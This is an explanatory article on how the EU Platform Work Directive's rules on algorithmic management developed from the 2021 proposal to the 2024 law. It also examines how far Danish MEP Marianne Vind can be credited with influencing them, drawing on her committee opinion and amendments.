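# Marianne Vind and the EU Platform Work Directive's rules on algorithmic management

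## The directive, and who negotiated it for Parliament

The Platform Work Directive, formally Directive (EU) 2024/2831, is an EU law on the working conditions of people who get paid work through apps such as Uber, Wolt and Foodora. It sets out how member states should determine whether they are employees or self-employed. It also contains the EU's first rules on algorithmic management, which is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers, in place of or alongside human managers. The EU adopted the directive in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law.

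Marianne Vind is a Danish Social Democrat and former trade union officer who has sat in the European Parliament since 2019, in the centre-left group of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D). She dealt with platform work in the Committee on Employment and Social Affairs (EMPL), which was in charge of the directive. There is no known record of her taking part in the negotiations. Elisabetta Gualmini, an Italian member of the same group, led the talks for Parliament, and six members from other groups helped shape its position. Vind held no office on this file, so a claim that she influenced the rules on algorithmic management needs other support.

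### A courier and an app

Platform work is paid work organised through a digital labour platform, such as food delivery, ride-hailing or online tasks. A bicycle courier delivering restaurant meals in Copenhagen, for example, might have no shift manager. Software offers the courier an order and a fee, with a short time to accept. The app records the courier's position during the ride, and the customer leaves a rating afterwards. The software combines ratings, delivery times and refused orders into a score that affects which orders come next. After a complaint or a run of low scores, the app may suspend the account, leaving the courier with no income from the platform, possibly without anyone at the company having looked at the case.

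In this example, the software that tracks and scores the courier is an automated monitoring system, which electronically supervises or evaluates people's work. The software that hands out orders and suspends the account is an automated decision-making system, which takes or supports decisions that significantly affect people who work through the platform. A single program can do both. Human oversight is the platform's duty to have people with the competence and authority to evaluate these systems and override their decisions. Human review is the courier's right to have a person explain and reconsider a particular decision, such as the suspension. The courier still needs this right because a capable oversight team might study error rates every quarter and still leave this courier without an answer.

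Whether the courier has an employer is a separate legal matter. Anyone who does platform work, employed or self-employed, is a "person performing platform work". A "platform worker" is a person in that group who has an employment relationship or is deemed by law to have one. The directive presumes that a person is employed unless the platform proves otherwise. Status is harder to judge when software manages the work, because an app that sets the fee and penalises refusals does much of what a boss does without a visible boss, as the Commission pointed out when it proposed the law. According to the summary in *Improving working conditions of persons working through digital labour platforms*, on Parltrack, an independent site that republishes Parliament's records, about nine in ten platforms active in the EU classified their people as self-employed. The Commission thought that most of these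 people really were autonomous, but it expected action on misclassification to turn between 1.72 and 4.1 million of them into employees.

In 2021 the Commission put the whole platform workforce at more than 28 million and forecast 43 million by 2025. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) gives about 43 million as the present number. Since this matches the old forecast, it is safer to treat it as an estimate than as a count.

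A Wolt driver in Trondheim described something close to the Copenhagen example. The driver, quoted in Nordic Labour Journal's *EU directive gives Nordic platform workers new hope*, complained that the company could withdraw some or all of the payment for a delivery if a customer objected. This is one driver's account, and Norway is outside the EU. Stine Rasmussen, a researcher at Aalborg University, told the same journal that Danish and Norwegian research links work run by algorithms to stress and time pressure. Rasmussen also doubted that openness would be enough, because some platforms' algorithms are so complex that outsiders can hardly tell how a change to them affects workers.

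### From proposal to national law

A directive requires each member state to achieve a given result but lets it write its own national law to do so. The process starts with a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive, which published this one on 9 December 2021. Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, must then agree on one text. Pape (2022) describes the two institutions as on an equal footing in this procedure in *Improving the working conditions of platform workers*, a briefing from Parliament's research service.

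In Parliament, a proposal goes to a committee, which for this directive was EMPL. One committee member drafts a report, in effect a list of changes to the Commission's text. Other members table amendments, and the committee votes on the result and on whether to open negotiations. A decision to negotiate then goes to the plenary, the full Parliament, and stands unless members ask for a vote. Members asked for one on this directive, and the plenary confirmed the negotiating mandate in February 2023.

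Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a single text in closed meetings called trilogues, about which official papers reveal little. The Council of the EU's *Forslag til Europa-Parlamentets og Rådets direktiv om forbedring af arbejdsvilkårene for platformsarbejde* (2024), a note to the member states' ambassadors, mentions only a number of informal contacts between the three institutions. Negotiators work from a four-column table, which normally holds the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the evolving compromise. The Council's secretariat circulated one such table in November 2023, titled *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) and marked for a limited group of recipients. The columns sort the text by institution, so even a complete set of these tables would not show which member of Parliament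 had asked for a phrase.

Once the negotiators agree, both institutions vote, and by then an individual member can change very little. The European Parliament's plenary voting list for this file, *Improving working conditions in platform work*, presents the whole agreed text as a single amendment, number 187, in the committee's name. A member who liked the algorithmic management rules but disliked the presumption of employment therefore had to vote on both together. Parliament closed the first reading by adopting the amendment.

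The last step is transposition, in which member states write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline of 2 December 2026, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, which are listed with Haász's (2026) report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Denmark, which Vind represents, is not among them. On the day of the deadline the Commission was still urging governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Most of the new protection for a courier in Copenhagen therefore still depends on a Danish law.

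### What each office allows a member to do

The rapporteur drafts the committee's text and leads Parliament's negotiations on it. Gualmini presented a draft to EMPL on 19 May 2022, according to EUROGIP's *European Parliament reacts to the proposed directive* (2022), and then had to find a majority for it. Shadow rapporteurs follow and negotiate the file for other political groups, and much of the bargaining in Parliament takes place between them and the rapporteur before the committee votes. On this file they reached a preliminary agreement on 1 December 2022, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament committee ready to take position on ‘digital platform workers’ directive*. "Everyone gave up something and got something", Gualmini told Euractiv, in an article reposted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU*. Among other things, Gualmini gave up an attempt to extend the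 directive to all workers under algorithmic management, on platforms or off them.

An opinion rapporteur has a weaker position. This member drafts a committee opinion, which is one committee's non-binding advice to the committee in charge.

An ordinary member of the committee in charge can speak in its debates, table amendments and vote. A substitute can also speak and table amendments, but votes only in place of an absent full member. Each member shares these powers with many others. Parltrack lists 860 amendments tabled in EMPL on the directive, of which Vind signed nine.

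The committee's meeting of 12 December 2022 suggests that an ordinary member could do little by the end. It lasted 29 minutes, from 21:18 to 21:47, according to the European Parliament's *Processo verbale* (2022), the Italian version of the minutes. The committee heard a report on a different law and then voted twice on platform work, approving first Gualmini's report and then the mandate to negotiate. The minutes record no speaker on the directive. Members were voting on an agreement the rapporteur and the shadows had already made, according to Agence Europe's *Digital platform workers European Parliament rapporteur comfortably makes it through first step*.

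### The members who held those offices

Parltrack and Pape list the same rapporteur and six shadow rapporteurs. Parliament's Legislative Observatory, the official database of EU procedures, also credits the committee report to Gualmini (European Parliament, *Improving working conditions of persons working through digital labour platforms*, 2022). The Committee on Transport and Tourism (TRAN) advised EMPL, and Karima Delli was rapporteur for its opinion of 5 October 2022 (European Parliament, *Udtalelse fra Transport- og Turismeudvalget til Udvalget om Beskæftigelse og Sociale Anliggender*, 2022).

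| Member | Political group | Office on the directive | Seat in EMPL at the vote of 12 December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elisabetta Gualmini | S&D | Rapporteur | Full member |
| Dennis Radtke | European People's Party (EPP) | Shadow rapporteur | Full member |
| Lucia Ďuriš Nicholsonová | Renew Europe | Shadow rapporteur | Full member |
| Kim van Sparrentak | Greens/EFA | Shadow rapporteur | Substitute |
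| Elena Lizzi | Identity and Democracy (ID) | Shadow rapporteur | Full member |
| Anna Zalewska | European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | Shadow rapporteur | Substitute |
| Leila Chaibi | The Left | Shadow rapporteur | Full member |
| Karima Delli | Greens/EFA | Opinion rapporteur for TRAN | None recorded |
| Marianne Vind | S&D | None | Full member |

Van Sparrentak and Zalewska negotiated for their groups although they were substitute members of the committee, while Vind was a full member but had no negotiating role. Negotiators did not always support the result. Zalewska voted against both the report and the mandate, and Ďuriš Nicholsonová voted for the report but against the mandate. Vind voted for both, as did the eleven other S&D members who took part, so these votes show agreement with the group's line but no position particular to Vind.

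The parties' accounts are consistent with the list. Aziz-Rohlje (2024), in *Delivering stronger rights for platform workers*, writes for Renew Europe that Ďuriš Nicholsonová "represented Renew Europe in the negotiations", and Greens/EFA's *Final agreement on improving conditions for platform workers* identifies van Sparrentak as shadow rapporteur on the file. Parltrack's page on Lizzi's work on the directive, *Activities of Elena LIZZI related to 2021/0414(COD)*, includes a shadow report as well as amendments, while its page for Vind, *9 Amendments of Marianne VIND related to 2021/0414(COD)*, contains only amendments.

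It is unsurprising that Vind was not one of the shadows, since political groups normally appoint a shadow when the rapporteur comes from another group, and this rapporteur, Gualmini, came from S&D. She was the obvious choice for the group's one leading post in EMPL because, according to Parltrack, she had been S&D's shadow on Parliament's 2021 resolution on platform work. Four of the six shadows on the directive had also been shadows on that resolution. Vind had worked on the resolution in the other committee, TRAN, where she drafted the opinion.

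The list has a gap for TRAN. Parltrack names five shadow rapporteurs for Delli's opinion on the directive, none of them from S&D. Someone in the group presumably followed the opinion, and Vind is a reasonable guess because she had drafted the previous one. Parltrack's lists are probably incomplete for everyone, since the one for the 2021 opinion names only one shadow rapporteur, although members tabled 141 amendments to it.

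### Vind's seat and union background

Vind came to Parliament from the Danish union movement. She trained as a laboratory technician, chaired the technicians' association Dansk Laborant-Forening from 2006 to 2011, and was then vice-chair of HK Privat, a union for private-sector employees, until 2019. Rasmussen told the Nordic Labour Journal that Danish unions had criticised platforms, particularly those for cleaning and food delivery, for refusing an employer's responsibilities. Vind's background makes her interest in platform work easy to understand, but it isn't evidence of what she did about it in Brussels.

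S&D's profile page for Marianne Vind lists her as a full member of EMPL and a substitute in TRAN and the women's rights committee. It gives her role within the group only as "member". The page covers the parliamentary term that began in 2024, after the negotiations had ended, so it does not rule out an earlier role. Statements from the time of the negotiations are better evidence. When the first provisional deal was reached, S&D quoted Gualmini as Parliament's rapporteur. Another S&D release on the directive also quoted Agnes Jongerius, identifying her as the group's spokesperson on employment and social rights. No known source gives Vind an informal role, either as a second negotiator for the group or as its link to the Danish delegation.

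Vind may still have worked on the directive informally. Before a committee votes, each group's members on that committee meet to agree on a common line, and a member with union contacts can take a case or a proposed sentence directly to the rapporteur. Vind had that access because she and Gualmini belonged to the same group and committee. The groups do not publish minutes of these meetings, and any idea Gualmini took from a colleague would have gone into the draft report under her own name. Vind's party also led the Danish government, which had a vote in the Council, throughout the negotiations. A conversation between Vind and a Danish minister would not appear in Parliament's files unless one of them later described it.

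## What Vind drafted and proposed, 2021 to 2022

Vind's written work is better documented than her conversations. In 2021 she drafted TRAN's opinion on a resolution in which Parliament asked the Commission for a law on platform work. In June 2022, six months after the Commission proposed that law, she signed nine amendments to it. The opinion covers algorithmic management at greater length than the amendments, but most of its demands on the subject were not in Vind's draft and resemble proposals by other members.

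### TRAN's demands on algorithms

The opinion of April 2021 has ten lettered recitals of background and fourteen numbered paragraphs of the committee's requests. TRAN addressed it to EMPL, where Sylvie Brunet, a French member of Renew Europe, was preparing the resolution. Paragraphs 6 to 8 of the Danish version, the European Parliament's *Rimelige arbejdsvilkår, rettigheder og social beskyttelse for platformsarbejdstagere* (2021), concern algorithms and data.

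In paragraph 6 the committee stressed the need for transparency and non-discrimination on transport, delivery and tourism platforms, especially in algorithms that allocate tasks, set prices, rank people or run rating and reward systems. The paragraph therefore covers a courier's orders, fees and score. The committee did not specify what a platform would have to disclose, or whether the information should go to the courier, a union or a public authority.

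In paragraph 7, the committee welcomed artificial intelligence but wanted platforms to use it in ways that protect workers' health, safety, privacy and working conditions. It stressed human oversight of management decisions and workers' right to appeal, but did not say that a human had to hear the appeal. It also asked the Commission to consider giving an existing EU agency the power to monitor the use of AI on transport and tourism platforms, enforce the rules and impose penalties. The directive instead leaves enforcement to national authorities.

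In paragraph 8 the committee asked for workers to have access to data and the right to move it between platforms, in a form the next platform could use. It also urged member states to make full use of Article 88 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which lets a country adopt more specific rules on employees' data through legislation or collective agreements. This would suit Denmark, where collective agreements regulate much of working life. But Article 88 is about employees, so a courier the platform treats as self-employed might gain nothing from it until a court or authority had settled their status.

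TRAN adopted the opinion on 15 April 2021 by 39 votes to 9, with no abstentions. Five Greens, three members of The Left and one member outside the groups voted against, including Karima Delli and Leila Chaibi, who both later held offices on the directive. S&D, the EPP and Renew voted in favour, as did every ECR and ID member who took part, which was an unusual majority for a former union officer's text on workers' rights.

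### How the committee changed Vind's draft

Most of Vind's wording survives in the 141 amendments to the draft, because members reprinted the passages they wanted to change. The draft had two recitals and eight paragraphs. In recital B, Vind wrote that precarious self-employment on platforms was increasing, particularly in low-skilled driving and delivery work. In paragraph 3, she asked member states to consider definitions of self-employment that included a presumption of employment. In paragraph 4, she expressed scepticism about a third category between employee and self-employed. Parltrack lists amendments that repeat both paragraphs almost unchanged.

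The presumption and the scepticism about a third category both disappeared. José Ramón Bauzá Díaz, Renew's shadow rapporteur on the opinion, proposed deleting the presumption and leaving room for "new and innovative business models", according to Parltrack's *Activities of José Ramón BAUZÁ DÍAZ related to 2019/2186(INI)*. Paragraph 4 of the adopted opinion contains similar words about business models. Elżbieta Łukacijewska of the EPP wanted to delete Vind's paragraph on the third category, as Parltrack's *11 Amendments of Elżbieta Katarzyna ŁUKACIJEWSKA related to 2019/2186(INI)* shows.

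The committee changed the direction of recital B, which now credited platforms with creating businesses, jobs and flexible work, and with opening the labour market to groups that often face discrimination. Bauzá Díaz had proposed the emphasis on job creation during the pandemic, and Łukacijewska had proposed a recital on opportunities for those groups. The committee kept part of Vind's warning about low-skilled driving and delivery work in recital D, noting that many such jobs lack guaranteed social protection and that courts had found some transport workers misclassified.

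The committee added more on algorithms than it removed. Parltrack's *4 Amendments of Julie LECHANTEUX related to 2019/2186(INI)* reprints passages of Vind's draft that called for data portability and for transparency and non-discrimination in algorithms affecting "service, allocation of tasks, pricing, and advertising". No known passage of the draft mentions human oversight or a right to appeal. Both are in an amendment by Tilly Metz, the Greens' shadow rapporteur, who wanted "mandatory human oversight" of decisions such as hiring, firing and appraisals (Parltrack's *Activities of Tilly METZ related to 2019/2186(INI)*). The committee adopted both ideas but left out the word "mandatory" and Metz's request for co-determination, which would have given workers a share in decisions about the algorithms.

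Vind probably helped to get Metz's ideas into the text. The European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 14 april 2021* (2021) records that TRAN adopted all the compromise amendments but only six of the members' own, and Metz's was not among them. Compromise amendments usually combine several members' proposals, and as rapporteur Vind would normally have led the work on them. She can take some credit for the result, though Metz, who later voted against the opinion, had put the demand in writing.

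Josianne Cutajar, a Maltese member of Vind's S&D group, made two more specific proposals. She wanted the Commission to look into audits of platforms' algorithms, and workers to be notified of changes in how platforms set pay and allocate tasks. Couriers would have learned more from such notices than from a general call for transparency. Both proposals are in Parltrack's *22 Amendments of Josianne CUTAJAR related to 2019/2186(INI)*, but neither is in the adopted opinion.

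The proposal for an EU supervisor goes back to at least May 2020, when TRAN was working on an opinion about digital services. The draft opinion seems already to have included a European authority for online platforms. Vind proposed an addition on regulating and overseeing platforms' algorithms, to avoid "discrimination, misinformation and exploitation of workers", according to Parltrack's *21 Amendments of Marianne VIND related to 2020/2018(INL)*. This shows her interest in the subject at least nineteen months before the Commission proposed the directive. The same 2020 text has a sentence on transparent algorithms that closely resembles the one in Vind's 2021 draft. The later version adds non-discrimination and the allocation of tasks, which matter more to workers than to customers.

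### The unions' criticism

The European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF) found some constructive demands in the opinion but called it a "diluted message" in *European Parliament TRAN Committee opinion fails to take a stance*. The ETF said the opinion lacked a clear demand for a presumption of employment. It feared that the wording on new business models left room for a third category of worker with only some labour rights. It also objected that recital B treated an oversupply of riders as job creation, although the oversupply was pushing down their average fees. The committee mentioned "several" rulings on misclassification, while the ETF counted 41 in Spain alone. The ETF did not comment on the paragraphs about algorithms.

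This is a fair description of what TRAN adopted, but it applies much less to Vind's draft, which contained the presumption, the doubts about a third category and the warning about precarious work. The draft was still cautious, since Vind only asked governments to consider a presumption. Anne-Sophie Pelletier of The Left wanted the EU and its member states to provide for one and to reject any form of third status, according to Parltrack's *7 Amendments of Anne-Sophie PELLETIER related to 2019/2186(INI)*. Pelletier also wanted platforms to consult workers before changing their algorithms. The committee adopted none of these proposals, which probably explains why The Left voted against. Vind voted for the weakened text and so shares responsibility for it.

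### What reached the September 2021 resolution

In the plenary debate of 13 September 2021, Vind returned to her original position. Speaking for TRAN, she said that an "employee light" category "would be poison to the European social labour market model" (Rogal, 2021, *Platform workers, such as Uber drivers are employees not self-employed say MEPs*). TRAN had removed a milder version of this view from her draft.

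Parliament adopted Brunet's resolution by 524 votes to 39, with 124 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Fair working conditions, rights and social protection for platform workers* (2021). Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for ambitious EU legislative initiative* noted that the plenary changed nothing in EMPL's report. TRAN could therefore have influenced the text only at the committee stage. The table compares the three texts, using the official summary for the resolution.

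| Subject | Vind's draft | TRAN's opinion, April 2021 | Parliament's resolution, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of employment | Member states should consider it | No demand | The Commission should propose it |
| Third category of worker | Sceptical | No position | Excluded, according to Brunet in the debate |
| Transparent algorithms | Tasks, prices and advertising | Also rankings, ratings and rewards | Tasks, ratings, prices and deactivation, with clear explanations |
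| Human oversight | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Challenging a decision | None known | Right to appeal | Decisions should be contestable and, where appropriate, reversible |
| EU agency to supervise AI | None known | The Commission should examine it | Not in the summary |
| Moving data between platforms | Yes | Yes, with access to data | Not in the summary |

On employment status, the resolution is closer to Vind's draft than to the opinion she got through committee. This is weak evidence that she influenced it, because the opinion EMPL received did not include the presumption of employment, and EMPL's own members were already proposing one.

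The resolution also overlaps with the opinion on oversight and appeals, but its wording is closer to Metz's amendments. Metz had written that workers have a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, "which means there must be human oversight". The Parltrack summary of the resolution has almost the same sentence. It also includes a request to protect workers' non-discrimination, privacy and human dignity when platforms use AI, which matches another of Metz's amendments. Metz may have supplied the wording to colleagues in EMPL, or both committees may have borrowed it from an older text, but neither explanation involves Vind's draft.

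The resolution matches TRAN's requests more closely on transport, the committee's own subject. Parliament asked for accident insurance for transport and delivery workers and protective equipment for people who work on location. TRAN had asked for both, particularly for cyclists. The wording on cyclists was again Metz's, from an amendment that the committee adopted separately.

According to Rogal, Nicolas Schmit, the jobs commissioner, called Brunet's report "inspirational" in the debate, but he was praising the report as a whole. There is a clearer link to the directive in TRAN's 2022 opinion on the Commission's proposal, where Delli wrote that she was building on the previous year's opinion, even though she had voted against it. This connects Vind's work to the legislative process, though only to another committee opinion.

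### The nine amendments of June 2022

Once the directive had been proposed, members could try to amend it. Parltrack attributes nine amendments to Vind but does not show whether anyone else signed them. It also runs deleted and added words together, so readers must infer the intended text of some amendments. Eight concern the directive's scope, employment status or collective bargaining, and only amendment 864 belongs to the chapter on algorithmic management.

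Two amendments deal with what counts as a platform. In amendment 483, Vind apparently wanted to replace the opening of the Commission's definition with a broad test, "making significant use of electronic means" to organise a service. A company whose human dispatchers assigned jobs through a website might have met that test. The final directive's definition is narrower, as it also requires a platform to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems. Amendment 534 seems to delete a sentence limiting the definition to services in which organising people's work is more than a minor part. The final article also omits that sentence, but it adds an exclusion, not in Vind's amendment, for services that let non-professionals resell goods.

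The amendments on employment status show more of a union officer's concerns. Under amendment 591, the presumption of employment would also apply when unions take industrial action over collective agreements. Vind replaced "authorities" with "bodies" and added collective agreements to the rules those bodies enforce. The change fits the Danish system, where unions and employers enforce much of labour law. In the final directive, the presumption applies in administrative and judicial proceedings about a person's status, and the provision does not mention industrial action.

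Amendment 557 would have required platforms "exerting the prerogatives of employers" to meet employers' obligations under national law and the relevant collective agreements. It would also have given platform workers full worker status, including the right to organise and bargain. The directive contains no such general rule, and a platform takes on an employer's duties once an employment relationship is established.

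Amendment 765 would have made member states regularly review "these conditions" with unions and employers. It does not specify which conditions, and it is numbered as a third new paragraph although Vind's list contains no first or second. It may therefore have belonged to a larger set that several members prepared together. The final directive leaves each country to define the facts that trigger the presumption, so there was no common EU list to review.

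In amendment 697, Vind asked for guidelines on how the responsible bodies should "proactively apply" the presumption. The final directive requires guidance for national authorities on finding and pursuing platforms that break the rules. But the Commission's proposal had already included guidance for enforcement authorities, so this requirement could have been included without Vind's amendment.

### Consultation on working conditions

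Amendment 864 would have added a paragraph to the Commission's article on human monitoring of automated systems, requiring platforms to consult platform workers and workers' representatives on all questions about working conditions, including health and safety.

Vind took most of the sentence from existing law. Article 11 of Directive 89/391/EEC, the EU's general law on health and safety at work, requires employers to consult workers and their representatives and to "allow them to take part in discussions on all questions" relating to safety and health. Amendment 864 names digital labour platforms instead of employers and widens the subject from health and safety to working conditions in general.

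Under the second change, a platform that planned to cut fees or shorten the time for accepting an order would have had to discuss the plan even if no one could show a health risk and the software stayed the same. The Commission had proposed consultation only on introducing automated systems or substantially changing them. Vind's wording would still have left the decision to the platform. It also covered only platform workers, so a courier who was genuinely self-employed would have had no right to take part.

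The final directive requires consultation on the health and safety risks of automated systems and refers expressly to Article 11 of the 1989 directive. It separately requires consultation about the systems themselves, but not about all working conditions. It therefore overlaps with the part of amendment 864 that Vind had borrowed but does not include the part she added.

### Why similar wording proves little

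At least two of the other amendments also reuse older texts. Amendment 185 reproduces Principle 8, on consulting unions and employers, from the European Pillar of Social Rights, a 2017 declaration by the EU institutions. Amendment 325 replaces the Commission's recital on voluntary benefits for the self-employed, such as insurance, with a passage about protecting women, young people, migrants and other vulnerable workers. Nearly all of that passage comes from the International Labour Organization's 2006 recommendation on the employment relationship, with undocumented migrants added. Any member or official could have drawn on the same texts without reading Vind's amendments.

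Members also borrow from one another, so the name on an amendment is not a reliable guide to who first wrote it. The phrase "exerting the prerogatives of employers" in amendment 557 also appears in one of Parltrack's February 2021 entries for Metz, as part of an amendment to Vind's own draft. In the other direction, Cutajar in 2021 repeated most of a passage that Vind had proposed in 2020 on an international system of minimum rights for platform workers.

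Individual authorship is even harder to trace in EMPL's report. The committee's changes reached the plenary as the European Parliament's *Amendments 001-186 by the Committee on Employment and Social Affairs* (2024), all in the committee's name. A list of the tabled amendments that each compromise replaced would help only a little, because such lists normally include amendments whose ideas were rejected as well as those whose ideas were adopted. A negotiator's statement that a particular phrase came from Vind would be stronger evidence, as would a dated draft in which the phrase first appeared at her request.

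## How the algorithmic management rules changed from proposal to law

The Commission's December 2021 proposal already covered most of the subjects in the directive's chapter on algorithmic management. Parliament and the Council mainly changed how strict the rules were. Parliament made the most important addition, a requirement that a person make any decision to suspend or terminate an account.

In June 2023, before the first trilogue, the Council of the EU circulated a table setting three of the texts side by side: the Commission's proposal, EMPL's report of December 2022 (by then Parliament's negotiating mandate) and the Council's general approach (the common position ministers had just reached). The fourth is the law itself, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024). The rules in Articles 6 to 10 of the proposal are now in Articles 7 to 15 of the directive.

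### Limits on personal data

Article 6(5) of the Commission's proposal limited platforms to processing data "strictly necessary" for the worker's contract. It also banned four kinds of data: data on emotional state, data on private conversations, data on health (with exceptions), and any data collected while the worker was not offering or doing platform work. EMPL kept the necessity test and roughly doubled the list of banned data. The Council dropped the test and the ban on health data.

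Article 7 of the directive has no general test but contains six bans, so it is closer to EMPL's list than to the Council's. A platform may not use its automated systems to:

- process data on a person's emotional or psychological state;
- process data on private conversations, including those with other couriers or a union;
- collect data while the person is neither offering nor performing platform work;
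- predict whether people will exercise fundamental rights, such as taking collective action;
- infer traits such as ethnic origin, migration status, religion, health or union membership;
- identify a person by comparing biometric data, such as a face scan, with a database.

The last ban still allows an app to compare a courier's selfie with a photo the courier supplied earlier, if the GDPR permits it. EMPL had wanted to ban mandatory biometric identification altogether, along with "biometrics-based data" such as voice, gait and keystrokes. The directive still defines that term in recital 42, but no article uses it.

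Privacy International, a charity that campaigns against surveillance, wanted platforms to collect only the data needed to perform or assign work, and only during periods workers had agreed to. The directive does not go that far. The GDPR partly makes up for the loss of the Commission's test because it already limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose, although a platform can state purposes that go beyond a single contract. The timing rule leaves a larger gap, because a courier who is logged in and waiting for an order counts as offering work, so the app can keep recording the courier's position between deliveries.

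EMPL also added a rule, absent from the Commission's and the Council's articles, on data protection impact assessments, the written risk analyses that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. Article 8 of the directive classes all processing by these automated systems as high risk, so a platform must always do an assessment. It must ask the people doing the work and their representatives for their views, which the GDPR requires only "where appropriate". It must also give the finished assessment to workers' representatives, but a courier without a representative has no right under Article 8 to see it.

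### What platforms must disclose

The core of the transparency rule hardly changed. The Commission proposed that platforms tell workers which automated systems they used, what these systems monitored, which main parameters affected decisions and by how much, and on what grounds an account could be suspended or payment refused. Article 9 of the directive includes all of these requirements.

The European Parliament's employment committee (EMPL) added the purpose of the monitoring and the categories of data to what platforms must disclose, and required notice before a change that affects working conditions. The directive adopts these additions. Couriers receive a concise version of the information by their first working day and can request a detailed one. Workers' representatives automatically receive the detailed version before a system comes into use, and authorities receive it on request.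 Applicants receive a concise version before recruitment begins.

EMPL also added a requirement that platforms disclose the grounds for allocating tasks and the reasons for evaluations, but the final directive left it out. Under the directive, a courier can learn that ratings and response times affect the allocation of orders, and how much weight each has, but Article 9 does not entitle the courier to know why a particular order went to someone else.

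Equinet (2024), the European network of equality bodies, pointed out that customers' ratings can reflect their prejudices, and that criteria such as availability or response time can disadvantage some groups because of existing inequalities. Disclosure would show that ratings count, but someone would have to compare the results for different groups to find out whether customers rate couriers with foreign names lower. The ban on inferring ethnic origin might make platforms wary of such comparisons, although it covers systems that manage people and probably not a separate statistical study.

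Article 9 also lets people take their ratings and reviews with them to another platform, free of charge. EMPL proposed this, as TRAN had in more general terms in 2021. The articles in the Commission's and Council's versions contained no such rule.

### Human oversight and suspensions

The Commission proposed that platforms "regularly" evaluate the effects of automated decisions, using competent staff whom the platform could not punish for overriding the software. EMPL wanted an evaluation at least once a year, with workers' representatives involved. The Council set no interval. Article 10 of the directive requires an evaluation at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, and the evaluation must cover equal treatment.

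If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination at work, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, which can include changing or withdrawing the system. EMPL wanted a stricter rule, under which a platform that could neither avoid nor mitigate a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights would have had to stop using the system immediately. EMPL also wanted the assessments sent to the authorities, but the directive largely leaves platforms to evaluate themselves and lets authorities ask for the assessments.

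Under Article 10(5), only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account or contract, or take any other decision "of equivalent detriment". The Commission and the Council had not included this rule in their articles. The Council announced in June 2023 that it guaranteed human oversight for decisions such as suspending accounts, according to Otto Schmidt's *Rights for platform workers* (2023). But its articles gave people only an explanation and a review after the decision.

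EMPL's version went further than the final one and would also have barred software from taking disciplinary measures, changing agreed terms or making decisions that affect health and safety. Some of these may count as equally detrimental decisions under Article 10(5), but courts will have to decide. It is also unclear whether a person must make the decision to withhold payment for a delivery, which is what the Wolt driver in Trondheim complained about, because the directive requires written reasons for withholding payment but Article 10(5) does not mention it.

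The directive also does not specify how carefully the person must review a case, so an employee might approve each of the software's recommendations in a few seconds. The duty to give written reasons offers some protection, since a platform that cannot explain a suspension will find it hard to show that anyone considered the case.

### Explanation and human review

Parliament's changes did not always favour workers. Article 8 of the Commission's proposal gave a platform one week to answer a request for review, or two weeks if it was a small or medium-sized company. Parliament's EMPL committee extended these limits to two weeks and one month respectively. The Council set two weeks for every platform, and the directive does the same.

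The Commission's proposal let workers request a review of a decision only if they were dissatisfied with the explanation or believed that the decision infringed their rights. EMPL removed that condition and let workers' representatives request reviews too. The Council added a two-week limit for correcting a decision and a duty to prevent similar ones. Article 11 of the directive combines these changes.

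People can ask for an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person at the platform. For the most serious decisions, including suspensions and refusals to pay, the platform must give written reasons without being asked, by the day the decision takes effect.

These rights are most useful when the courier knows that a decision has been made. Couriers will notice a suspension, but if their ranking drops, they may notice only that they get fewer orders that evening. Recital 49 extends the right to an explanation to "the lack of a decision or a set of decisions", which could cover a run of missing orders. However, Article 11 itself mentions only decisions, and a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot create a right.

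### Health, safety and consultation

The health and safety rules changed less. The Commission wanted platforms to assess the risks of their automated systems, including accidents and psychological strain, take preventive measures, and avoid putting undue pressure on workers. These duties are now in Article 12. The directive adds a duty to consult platform workers or their representatives on these matters, which none of the three earlier texts had as a separate rule. It also requires measures against violence and harassment, such as reporting channels.

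Article 13 requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing an automated system. The representatives may bring in an expert. The Commission and the Council wanted platforms to pay for the expert only if they had more than 500 platform workers in the country, but the directive uses EMPL's threshold of 250. The Council also wanted to let governments cap the cost. The directive lets governments decide only how often representatives may request an expert, and requires the cost to be proportionate.

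The directive gives workers without representatives weaker rights than all three earlier texts did. The Commission and Council texts would have required platforms to consult these workers directly, and EMPL wanted both workers and representatives consulted. Article 14 of the directive only requires platforms to inform these workers. This could affect many couriers, who have no common workplace where they can meet and elect representatives. They can still take part in the consultation on health and safety under Article 12.

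### Which rules cover the self-employed

Most of the chapter applies to everyone who does platform work, but the self-employed do not have all the rights of platform workers.

| Rule in the directive | Platform workers | Genuinely self-employed people |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on personal data (Article 7) | Yes | Yes |
| Impact assessment (Article 8) | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency and moving data (Article 9) | Yes | Yes |
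| Human oversight and human decisions on suspension (Article 10) | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation and human review (Article 11) | Yes | Yes, except "business users" |
| Health and safety (Article 12) | Yes | No |
| Consultation on automated systems (Articles 13 and 14) | Yes | No |

The division follows from the directive's two legal bases in the EU treaties. One lets the EU set minimum working conditions for workers, and the other lets it protect anyone's personal data. The Council of the European Union (2023) separated the two kinds of rule in its general approach, as the French and Czech presidencies had done in earlier drafts. EMPL had tried to extend the health and safety duties to the self-employed, but the directive limits those duties to platform workers.

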